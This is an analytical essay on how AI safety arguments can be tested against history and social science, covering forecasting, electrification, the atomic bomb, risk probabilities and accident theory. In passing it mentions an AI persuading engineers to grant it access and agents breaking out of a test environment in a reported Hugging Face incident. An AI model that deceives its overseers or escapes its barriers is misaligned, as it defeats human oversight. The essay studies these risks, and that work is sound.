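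The condition about self-interest also leaves out much of what AI safety researchers fear. An AI system that wanted more access would only have to convince an engineer that a dangerous change was safe. It wouldn't have to persuade him to harm himself, and he could agree while trying to do his job well. That sort of persuasion depends on facts and arguments, which is much closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. But their participants had no training in spotting manipulation, no colleague to consult and no time to check the claims, whereas an engineer might have all three.

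Researchers could test the prediction as worded by comparing how well AI and experienced salespeople persuade people to choose the smaller of two real payments when nobody else benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor could help by saying in advance how large a lead for AI would count as meaningful.

### Can AI out-forecast people?

The forecasting results have changed quickly. In February, Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast world events, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters on a separate set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people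 came third and fourth.

The Cup tested general forecasting over one season. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a Slovenian newspaper report, gives examples of the questions: whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers, and what a barrel of Brent crude would cost. Few people would call the hantavirus question geopolitical. The AI systems also didn't compete against a coordinated team of trained forecasters with simple tools, the opponent Narayanan and Kapoor particularly had in mind.

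The significance of AI's three places in the top five depends on how many entrants were AI. Suppose AI and human entrants were equally good, so that the places fell at random. AI would take at least three of the top five places half the time if half of the hundreds of entrants were AI, but less than 1% of the time if only a tenth were. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and warns against concluding from them that AI equals the best human forecasters. His caution is more credible because he has a commercial reason to claim more.

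Parity would also follow from Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. If chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and skilled people are already near that limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. If AI's lead kept growing over several seasons, on questions about elections, wars and treaties, that would be evidence against the theory. Nobody has that evidence yet, so critics who call the prediction false are doing so too early.

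In forecasting too, AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes an agent that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Its author estimates that AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Good human forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of the people it beat in the Cup may have used it too.

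Predicting what will happen is also different from predicting what would happen if somebody acted. A system that sought influence would need to make the second kind of prediction, for instance to judge how an official would respond to a particular message. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there thought AI was improving but still behind the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap. A clear AI win on that benchmark would matter more for step 4 than another win in the Metaculus Cup.

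## Choosing and defending historical comparisons

Nobody can yet observe what AI does to a society over several decades, so both sides of the AI safety debate argue from historical comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity to explain why they expect slow change. AI safety advocates compare it with the atomic bomb to explain why governments should act before anything goes wrong. Both sides could keep adding examples, because history contains enough technologies to illustrate almost any forecast.

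A single case, such as an abandoned nuclear weapons programme, can refute a claim that something never happens. To support a prediction, a comparison needs a mechanism, meaning a cause that produced the effect in the earlier case and is also at work now. For example, if factories were slow to electrify because their owners had to rebuild them, AI should spread slowly wherever its users have to rebuild something. A similarity in importance alone would not support a prediction about how fast AI will spread.

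Calling a change a "revolution" does not explain how it happens. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, observes that nearly everyone born in the West since shortly after 1400 has lived through a period that some historians credibly call a revolution.

### The Industrial Revolution

Farrell and Shalizi treat AI as the latest stage of a very long Industrial Revolution, but historians have never agreed on how abrupt the original was. In the 1960s the standard estimates, by the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, were that British national output grew by about 2.1% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3.1% a year from 1801 to 1831. Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, put the rates at about 1.4% and 1.9%. Over the whole half-century, output grew almost fourfold on the old figures and a little more than doubled on the new ones. The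 population was growing too, so average income rose much more slowly. Output per head grew by about 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate at which it doubles in about 145 years.

Much of the disagreement comes from how to weigh a few fast-growing industries against many slower ones. Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew by about 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. Walther Hoffmann, who compiled an older index of industrial production, lacked data for some industries and assumed they had grown at the average rate of the rest. This doubled the effective weight of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each.

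Suppose, for simplicity, that every other industry exactly doubled its output. With the lower weights, total industrial output in 1815 is 0.06 × 23 + 0.06 × 4.5 + 0.88 × 2, or 3.4 times its 1770 level. With the higher weights, it is 4.8 times. Both calculations use the same figures for cotton and iron, so the difference comes entirely from the weights.

In *Rehabilitating the industrial revolution* (1992), Berg and Hudson defended the older view that the period was a real break with the past. They pointed out that people who lived through it had little doubt that something enormous was happening. They also argued that national accounts record the work of women and children badly, that change was concentrated in regions such as Lancashire, and that supposedly traditional trades were reorganising as well. Contemporary testimony is good evidence of what happened in Manchester, which a national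 average can't show, but it is weak evidence about the average itself, since a visitor to Manchester did not see the villages where little had changed.

Crafts later revised part of his own account. Newer research on employment found that far more people already worked in industry by the middle of the eighteenth century than he and Harley had assumed. This meant that fewer workers moved into industry during the revolution itself, so more of industry's growth must have come from higher output per worker. He concluded that industrial productivity had grown faster than the 1980s estimates suggested, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed, and that the Crafts–Harley view of national growth remained basically intact. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, says that the gradualists won the debate two decades ago. This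 is fair for national output, but Berg and Hudson also disputed what historians should measure, which better estimates of output can't settle.

When machines made yarn cheap, demand for weavers rose, and Britain had perhaps 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s. Power looms then took over the work, and by 1850 fewer than 50,000 remained. A weaver born in 1800 saw his trade boom and collapse within his working life, while national income grew at an unremarkable rate. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* uses the case to examine whether AI will restore middle-skill jobs or throw whole sectors out of work. People tend to forget the boom, but it shows that an occupation isn't necessarily safe just because its employment rises during the first years of AI.

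The historian Louis Hyman of Johns Hopkins University, who spoke on AI and history teaching at the American Historical Association's *Rewriting the Past?* (2026), takes a different lesson from the same period. He argued in a 2018 newspaper article that employers reorganised work before the factory machines arrived, and that decisions about organisation usually drive social change. The employment research fits his order of events, since much of the move from farming into industry took place before 1759. But that doesn't show that the machines added little. The weavers' trade had survived generations of organisation by merchants, and the power loom ended it in about thirty years.

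A historian can cite slow national growth to answer a forecast about the whole economy, but not one about a single laboratory or army.

### Why factories electrified slowly

The economist David (1990) wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* for colleagues who wondered why computers had done so little for measured productivity. He compared computers to electricity. The incandescent lamp dated from 1879 and the first central generating stations in New York and London from 1881, yet electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. In 1900, those inventions were about as old as the first memory chips and microprocessors of 1969 and 1970 were when David wrote.

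The reason was how owners had built their factories. A single steam engine turned shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners stacked several floors around the engine. The drive belts all ran at the same speed, as History News Network describes. Many of the first owners to adopt electricity kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, but this saved little.

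The larger gains came when factory owners gave every machine its own motor, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. They could then place machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine thought the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and capital.

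David attributed the delay mainly to factories that still worked. In a made-up example, a factory owner's steam plant costs $10,000 a year to run. An electric plant would cost only $7,000 a year to run, but he would have to borrow $50,000 at 8% to build it, adding $4,000 a year in interest. Switching would raise his annual costs to $11,000, so he keeps the steam plant. Years later it wears out, and replacing it would cost $40,000, or $3,200 a year in interest. Steam would now cost him $13,200 a year, so he switches to electricity, even though electricity has become no better or cheaper.

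The replacement of worn-out steam engines explains only part of the surge in American productivity in the 1920s. Changes in the labour market and in management also contributed, and Britain and Japan had different experiences with the same technology. But David's comparison of the computer with the dynamo did fairly well as a forecast. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor, though it slowed again a decade later. David also drew the comparison carefully, qualifying it immediately in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Computer and Dynamo*.

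In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) extends the lesson to AI. He thinks AI could prove as transformative as steam or electricity, but only after time and reorganisation. We can also predict which firms will be slow from the mechanism behind the delay. Old firms are likely to put off rebuilding around AI because their routines, contracts and software still work, while new firms have nothing to scrap. If new firms turn out to be just as slow, something else is causing the delay. AI laboratories are mostly young firms that design their work around their own models, so David's study gives little reason to expect a long delay there.

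In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argued that histories built on invention dates describe what was new in a period and overlook what people were using. A timeline of inventions places electricity in the 1880s, but steam still drove most American factories in 1900. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with hundreds of thousands of horses. Edgerton also recommended judging a technology against the next best alternative, since people who lacked the technology would have used something else.

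A chart of AI model releases is what Edgerton would call a timeline of inventions, so a researcher who shows one should also show how people use the models. His warning against mistaking such timelines for histories of use applies less well to technologies that matter even when they are rarely used, such as the atomic bomb, which has been used in war only twice.

### Electricity in war

Dafoe, who proposed the competition mechanism, also co-wrote *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), which examines how electricity affected military power between the mid-nineteenth century and the end of the First World War. Ding and Dafoe predicted that the effects would be broad and slow, even though armed forces might be expected to adopt new technology faster than factories do, because a rival can punish them for waiting. They also predicted that many of the effects would be indirect, because an electrified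 economy can make more weapons of every kind.

Militaries found varied uses for electricity. The French used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870, and by 1898 the forts in New York harbour had dynamos to power theirs. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. By 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each aim and fire their guns from one central position. During the war, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico.

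Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military can't exploit such a technology without a strong civilian industry. Russia gained little from its early lead in electronic warfare because its electrical industry was weak. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe check this explanation against submarines, which were new and disruptive in the same years but had few uses outside war. If Russia's problem had been a backward navy or a conservative officer corps, it should have fallen behind in submarines too.

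Part of the study's result follows from its definitions, since a general-purpose technology is by definition one with many uses. The study also defines "electricity" broadly enough to include the telegraph, which armies used before factories had electric motors. Its claim about industry is more informative because it could have turned out false, but the evidence comes mainly from one technology and two countries.

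If AI affects military power as electricity did, a state that gets a new model six months after its rival loses little, provided that its industry can put the model to use. That weakens the case for racing, and so bears on step 1 of the AI safety argument. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with nuclear fission, which had a narrow set of military uses. But even if most uses of AI take effect slowly, one may take effect quickly. For example, a model that found flaws in a rival's networks faster than anyone could repair them would give a state an advantage before the rest of its economy had adopted AI.

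### How often technology jumps

One example of slow change and one of sudden change can't settle which is more common, so AI Impacts tried counting cases. *Historical Continuity of Progress* (AI Impacts, 2019) describes the methods of the project, which several people had worked on since at least 2015, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends.

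The project extended each past trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new record delivered at once. If the longest bridge span had been growing by one metre a year, for example, a bridge 121 metres longer than the previous year's record would be a jump of 120 years. Grace found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead, and five more that put one ten to a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too messy for her to be confident.

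Nuclear weapons are on the list of ten. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump equals around three million years of progress if the earlier trend was linear, or about 5,600 years if it was exponential. Grace did not find a clear jump in the cost of producing an explosion of a given size, though she calls those estimates very uncertain. The break also looks smaller on Edgerton's test, because American bombers had already killed about as many people in one night over Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries.

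Some of the other jumps changed very little. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The transatlantic telegraph cable of the same year carried a 98-word message in 16 hours and failed after about a month. By contrast, computer chess progressed so smoothly that a four-year lead stands out, and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the present boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

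Grace found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of the trends. She and her colleagues chose many of the trends because somebody thought they might contain a jump, so she treats the figure as an upper bound. It is not the chance that AI progress will jump. Grace judged which jumps were clear, and she says much of the data is unreliable. Jumps were far more common in features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well the product performed.

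One of the jumps is more instructive than the count. Early aeroplanes improved steadily, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft range had passed the width of the ocean, so years of gradual progress in speed showed up in the record for crossings all at once. AI could surprise people in a similar way. If a task takes fifty steps and one bad error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task about 8% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time will complete it about 61% of the time.

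None of the five steps in the AI safety argument requires a sudden break, so evidence that progress has been smooth does not refute them. This matters to historians who expect the argument to depend on such a break. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people in the field have become less confident of an abrupt takeoff without giving up their basic assumptions.

### The atomic bomb

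People who have little else in common often compare AI with nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalls that leading AI scientists signed a statement in 2023 placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Sam Altman suggested a regulator like the one that licenses American nuclear plants. According to Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), some AI researchers treat histories of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, as required reading. The comparison has also been used to argue for building more advanced AI. A former head of an American military AI programme once called for a new Manhattan Project, saying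 that it would probably take one to create a machine with the competence of a three-year-old.

David Hecht, who teaches the history of the nuclear age at Bowdoin College, thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is partly sound. In The Bowdoin Orient's *Reflections on science history* (2026), he agrees with the columnist Michelle Goldberg that the makers of both technologies saw the danger from the start but were desperate to beat their competitors. With most technologies, he says, the risks became obvious only over time. He also thinks AI has more precedents than people notice, since people were handing part of their research to Google long before ChatGPT. But asked whether fears of AI come from memories of earlier machines, he said much of the fear seems specific to AI, which raises questions people haven't faced before. He called this a gut feeling.

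Hecht's main warning is that frightening people may not make them support restraint. After the Second World War, a group of scientists tried to persuade Americans that nuclear weapons were too dangerous for any one nation to hold. They frightened people, but most Americans concluded that their country should have more of the weapons than anyone else. Hecht, who takes the case from an article by Megan Barnhart Sethi, doubts that eloquent warnings alone will halt AI. Another possible explanation for the scientists' failure is that the United States proposed international control in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Still, an AI safety researcher who tells an American audience that AI is as dangerous as the bomb should expect some of them to want the United States to have it first.

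Hecht then qualified his own point. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, the 1972 American ban on DDT and the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals all relied partly on public alarm. He says opponents of the first two accepted them once they had a substitute, such as testing underground. He has trouble seeing what the substitute would be for AI.

Other critics object to the kind of danger that the bomb analogy implies. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, calls the analogy with nuclear war misleadingly simple and recommends a comparison with nuclear winter instead, in which damage spreads unpredictably through connected systems. This is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a machine that seizes power overnight. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historian of the IAEA questions whether AI is having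 an "Oppenheimer moment". The IAEA's work suggests one reason for doubt. Its inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium because these are scarce physical materials, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another.

The race to build the bomb may be the most useful part of the Manhattan Project's history. American scientists justified the bomb by the need to have it before Nazi Germany, but an article in Common Dreams points out that the German threat had largely receded by the time the project got going. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. A researcher who cites the project as proof that rivals force each other to act should therefore mention that Germany was hardly competing.

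### Testing a comparison

Before using a comparison, a speaker should write down the mechanism that the two cases share and the differences that would change how it works. The speaker should then look for similar cases that had the opposite outcome, and state what the comparison couldn't show even if it were otherwise right. People, including historians, tend to skip the search for contrary cases. A historian who replies that people have always feared new machines should also count the fears that came true, such as damage to the ozone layer.

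In the comparison of AI to electricity, the shared mechanism is that users gain most after they reorganise their work, but put this off while the old arrangement is still profitable. Some differences would shorten the delay. AI reaches most offices over existing wires, and it may be able to do part of the reorganising, such as rewriting a firm's old software, whereas a motor could not redesign the factory. Other differences could lengthen it. For example, a hospital can't be as sure what a language model will do as a factory owner was about a motor.

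Unlike electricity, the telegraph was adopted quickly. When a lasting transatlantic cable reached Newfoundland in 1866, people were sending messages within about a day, because merchants who already wrote letters to London had nothing to rebuild. By contrast, promoters of nuclear power in the 1950s expected it to run nearly everything, and it never did. No study of electricity can show whether an AI system will pursue goals that nobody gave it, because electricity has no goals. The comparison with electricity can still support a more limited claim, for example that most established firms will need years to get large gains from AI because they have to reorganise first. The same claim would allow that new firms, and the AI companies themselves, may need much less time.

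The mechanism behind "AI is like the atomic bomb" is that rivals build something they believe to be dangerous because each fears the other will get it first. One difference is that physicists could calculate roughly what a bomb would do, and after July 1945 they had seen one explode, while experts still disagree about whether AI could escape control. Another is that governments paid for the bomb and kept it secret, whereas companies sell AI to the public and need the income. If the argument is about restraint, the uninvention thesis also applies only partly to AI, as noted earlier.

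Biological weapons are the best contrary case. The United States renounced them in 1969, during the Cold War, which shows that a power can leave a race. Most states joined a ban that opened for signature in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which shows that an agreement without inspections may not end a race.

The researcher needs evidence from AI systems to show that AI is dangerous, let alone that it could kill everyone. The bomb can't show either, just as the *Great Eastern* can't show that AI will lose money. He could still tell the panel, "American scientists believed Germany was close behind, so they built a weapon that frightened them. Most carried on after learning that Germany wasn't close. Before we accept that a rival leaves us no choice about AI, somebody should find out how close the rival is."

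## Offering evidence that these scholars can check

AI safety researchers conclude that governments and companies should pay for safeguards against a harm that nobody has seen. To show that the harm is likely, they mostly offer thought experiments, forecasts and laboratory tests of AI models. Historians work from archives and case histories, and sociologists may spend months inside an organisation watching what people do.

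AI safety researchers and scholars of technology have reasons to doubt each other's evidence. A historian can't check a thought experiment against a record, and may doubt that a model would behave outside the laboratory as it did in a test. Safety researchers can reply that archives open after the event, which is too late if people can't undo it. Most of the scholars' case histories are also about disasters, so they rarely show how often the same conduct ended harmlessly.

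### Probabilities of catastrophe

Forecasts cause the most trouble, because stating a guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that a government owes its citizens reasons before it restricts their freedom, for instance by forbidding developers to release models openly. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for existential risk from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as research.

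An inductive estimate starts from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that an event can belong to many reference classes, which give different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him but argues that this isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities in any case. The choice of reference class might change a car insurance estimate by 20%, but it can change an estimate about AI completely.

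Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century. Both use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that happened in *s* of *n* past cases a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) in the next. The first forecaster counts centuries. Our species has survived about 3,000 of them, so he puts the chance of extinction from any cause at 1/3,002, or 0.03%, and the chance of extinction from AI can't be higher than that. The second counts human species that met a more capable rival. At least four, including the Neanderthals, were alive when modern humans spread across the world, and all died out, so she gets 5/6, or 83%.

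The two forecasters used the same formula, and their answers differ by a factor of 2,500. He assumed that this century resembles earlier ones, and she assumed that AI resembles a rival species. The whole dispute is about which comparison is right. Historians can at least argue with these assumptions once they know them, for example by asking whether modern humans caused the extinction of the Neanderthals. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss attempts to use animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. They say that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

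A deductive estimate starts from a theory of how the event happens. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Nuclear engineers draw fault trees, which work back from a failure to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forward from an initial fault. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) acknowledges that experts on AI catastrophe often dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers.

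The remaining estimates are subjective and rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor take their figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, concedes that there is no standard method for making such estimates.

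Agreement among risk estimates wouldn't necessarily make them more reliable. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question from a survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%, while 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models learn from much of the same text, including people's published guesses, so their agreement probably adds very little evidence.

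Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good track record couldn't show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it, and the second also reports it, but says 1% whenever it is lower. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better on a common scoring rule.

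This makes the problem look harder than it is, because an examiner could test forecasters entirely on rare events. If a forecaster correctly gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred questions would start to expose a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million. But the examiner would learn only that she overestimates the chances of the kinds of event in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor's better point is that no test includes anything much like extinction from AI.

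Later results from the tournament support them on this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions resolved so far and finds almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The same results weaken another of their claims, that superforecasters' numbers deserve more weight than those of AI experts. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from the experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

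### Why forecasters still give numbers

Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She points out that everybody who discusses policy makes forecasts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. People who avoid numbers use words such as "negligible", which different readers interpret very differently.

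Her best argument is that stating probabilities helps people see what would change somebody's mind. In her example, a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if a cyberattack that used AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The worried person already thought such an attack 80% likely, so her estimate would rise only to 10.2%. The sceptic thought it 1% likely, so his would rise by a much larger factor. They would still disagree about catastrophe, but they have found an event that both can watch for.

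Hickman has the sceptic raise his estimate of the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happens, which must be a slip. If he gives the attack a 1% chance, his estimate before it should already be at least one in 100,000, ten times the figure he started with. The slip rather helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if she had written that he became "much more worried".

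She also describes how Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022. Two days before the second forecast, Al Jazeera had published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasters can help with a unique event, but Russia had invaded Ukraine before, and everyone learned the answer within weeks.

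Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can give probabilities for events that never repeat, but they object to governments relying on these estimates. Officials, however, often need to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by a tenth. It is worth buying if that chance is above 1%, and officials can debate whether it is without agreeing on an exact figure.

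The defence is weaker for extinction. If the loss is almost unlimited, almost any probability justifies almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's argument for believing in God. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a single probability can be informative if its time horizon, evidence, assumptions about deployment and definition of the outcome are clear. Otherwise, it recommends asking which safeguards would work under a range of plausible conditions. A researcher speaking to historians should start with that question. If asked for a probability, the researcher should give a range, name the reference class, and say what event would change the estimate.

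### Normal accidents

Engineers often act to prevent a harm without knowing how likely it is. Scholars of technology have studied how they do this and why it sometimes fails, so both people on the panel can use the research.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually be fixed before it spreads. A nuclear plant has both properties. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it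 had closed. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water, and part of the core melted. By "normal", Perrow meant that such accidents follow from how the system is built, not that they are frequent.

Hundreds of AI agents that exchange messages, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face, seem to fit Perrow's description. They interact in ways nobody planned, and they can act faster than people can read. If Perrow was right, such a system is dangerous even when no agent has goals of its own, so a researcher can defend step 5 to this audience without first persuading them that AI systems have agency. But Perrow's theory doesn't predict when an accident will happen or that it will be irreversible.

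Perrow's argument also applies to the researcher's own remedy, because each new safeguard adds parts that can interact and so may make an accident more likely. Scholars of "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with few accidents, are more hopeful about added controls. *Unsafe at any AUC* follows the engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks that controls help if designers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system, and that removing a hazard is better than controlling it. Removing the hazard from a test of hacking ability might mean using computers with no physical connection to the internet, instead of software barriers that an agent could breach.

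### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had designed the joints to keep hot gas from damaging the rings. When early flights came back with damaged rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. They later accepted worse damage, usually while following NASA's procedures. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold would stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

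*Unsafe at any AUC* (by Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs) describes a more recent example, from Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. A historian could look for the same pattern at an AI company by comparing each revision of a safety test with the results just before it. If the company tended to loosen a test soon after a model failed it, she would have evidence of danger before any disaster, in the sort of documents she trusts.

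She would still have to allow for hindsight, because Vaughan knew the shuttle had been lost when she began reading the memos. Vaughan's study shows how people can come to discount a warning, but not how often that ends in disaster.

Kroll and colleagues find several other conditions that preceded disasters, such as constant rushing and a reluctance to hear bad news, and they see the same conditions in the AI industry. They also warn, borrowing a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey, that companies can't install a "safety culture" as if it were an operating system. For instance, appointing an official critic to each project may do little, because in experiments, people assigned to argue against a plan had little effect on their group. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision.

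Kroll and colleagues prefer commitments that managers make in advance. Some internet companies set a limit on how much downtime they will tolerate and delay new features once a service has exceeded it. Managers can override the limit, but they then have to hold a review. An AI company could similarly announce, before it trains a model, which test results would stop the release.

*Unsafe at any AUC* is less convincing when it dismisses questions about hypothetical future AI, because it also recommends "premortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. A premortem is a thought experiment, and it isn't clear why a team should imagine the failure of this year's system but not next year's. The researcher could offer his own scenario as a premortem, as long as he names a particular company, system and set of safeguards.

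### Reading a company's incident report

A sociologist reading an AI company's incident report would consider why someone wrote it and where the story begins. A report that begins when the agents broke out omits the period when people chose the test, set the deadline and approved the barriers. She would also notice that a phrase such as "was misconfigured" leaves out who made the mistake.

A scholar in these fields would pay particular attention to who gets blamed. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Madeleine Elish, who studies automation, calls a person in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system. An AI company's report could blame the model itself in the same way.

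Even an honest technical report may leave out earlier incidents that did no damage, warnings from staff, managers' reasons for rejecting those warnings, and the release schedule. An outside investigation can leave these out too. Judging by its title, METR's report on the July break-in covers the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so somebody else would have to investigate the people at OpenAI.

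Kroll and colleagues ask for traceability, which lets an investigator work back from a failure to the decisions behind it. Asking for more paperwork instead may not help, since companies can produce documents as a formality or bury the important ones. Software developers already keep complete histories of their code, but their records of why they changed a system's goals are patchy at best.

### Norms for AI safety research

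In July 2026 Navaie, whose pilot study found no independent checks in ten alignment papers, proposed a code of eight norms. Researchers should:

1. register their plans in advance and release their materials
2. report failures, funding and conflicts of interest
3. match the strength of their claims to the evidence
4. get independent verification
5. preserve their data and models
6. invite attempts to break their results
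7. keep a register of what they don't know
8. separate speculation from fact and say which decisions a result can support

Independent verification would do the most to answer the charge that AI safety is a closed community, but only if the verifiers come from outside it. Navaie would use a lottery to choose some of the claims to check, so that researchers couldn't offer only their best work, and suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for such checks. Under his wording, one AI safety group could still check another. A sociologist would want at least some of the checkers to have different funders and expectations about AI from the researchers they check.

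The register of unknowns has to include findings that would prove the researcher wrong, so it would help with historians who suspect that nothing could count against the argument. Current practice also looks worst on this norm. When Navaie applied his code to eight influential papers, all of them scored zero on it, though he did most of the scoring himself.

Other norms would matter less to this audience. Preserving data helps someone who doubts that an experiment would give the same result twice, but a historian is more likely to accept the result and doubt that it applies much outside the laboratory. Routine attempts to disprove results could also become a ritual, like the appointed critic.

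AI safety researchers sometimes have to withhold details that could help an attacker. Navaie proposes that a named committee publish the reason, the kind of material withheld and a date for reviewing the decision. Historians are used to closed archives and should find this reasonable. The code has a bigger gap, which is that it covers research records but not management. An outsider could learn how a team tested a model, but not why an executive released it, so the code needs the traceability that Kroll and colleagues describe.

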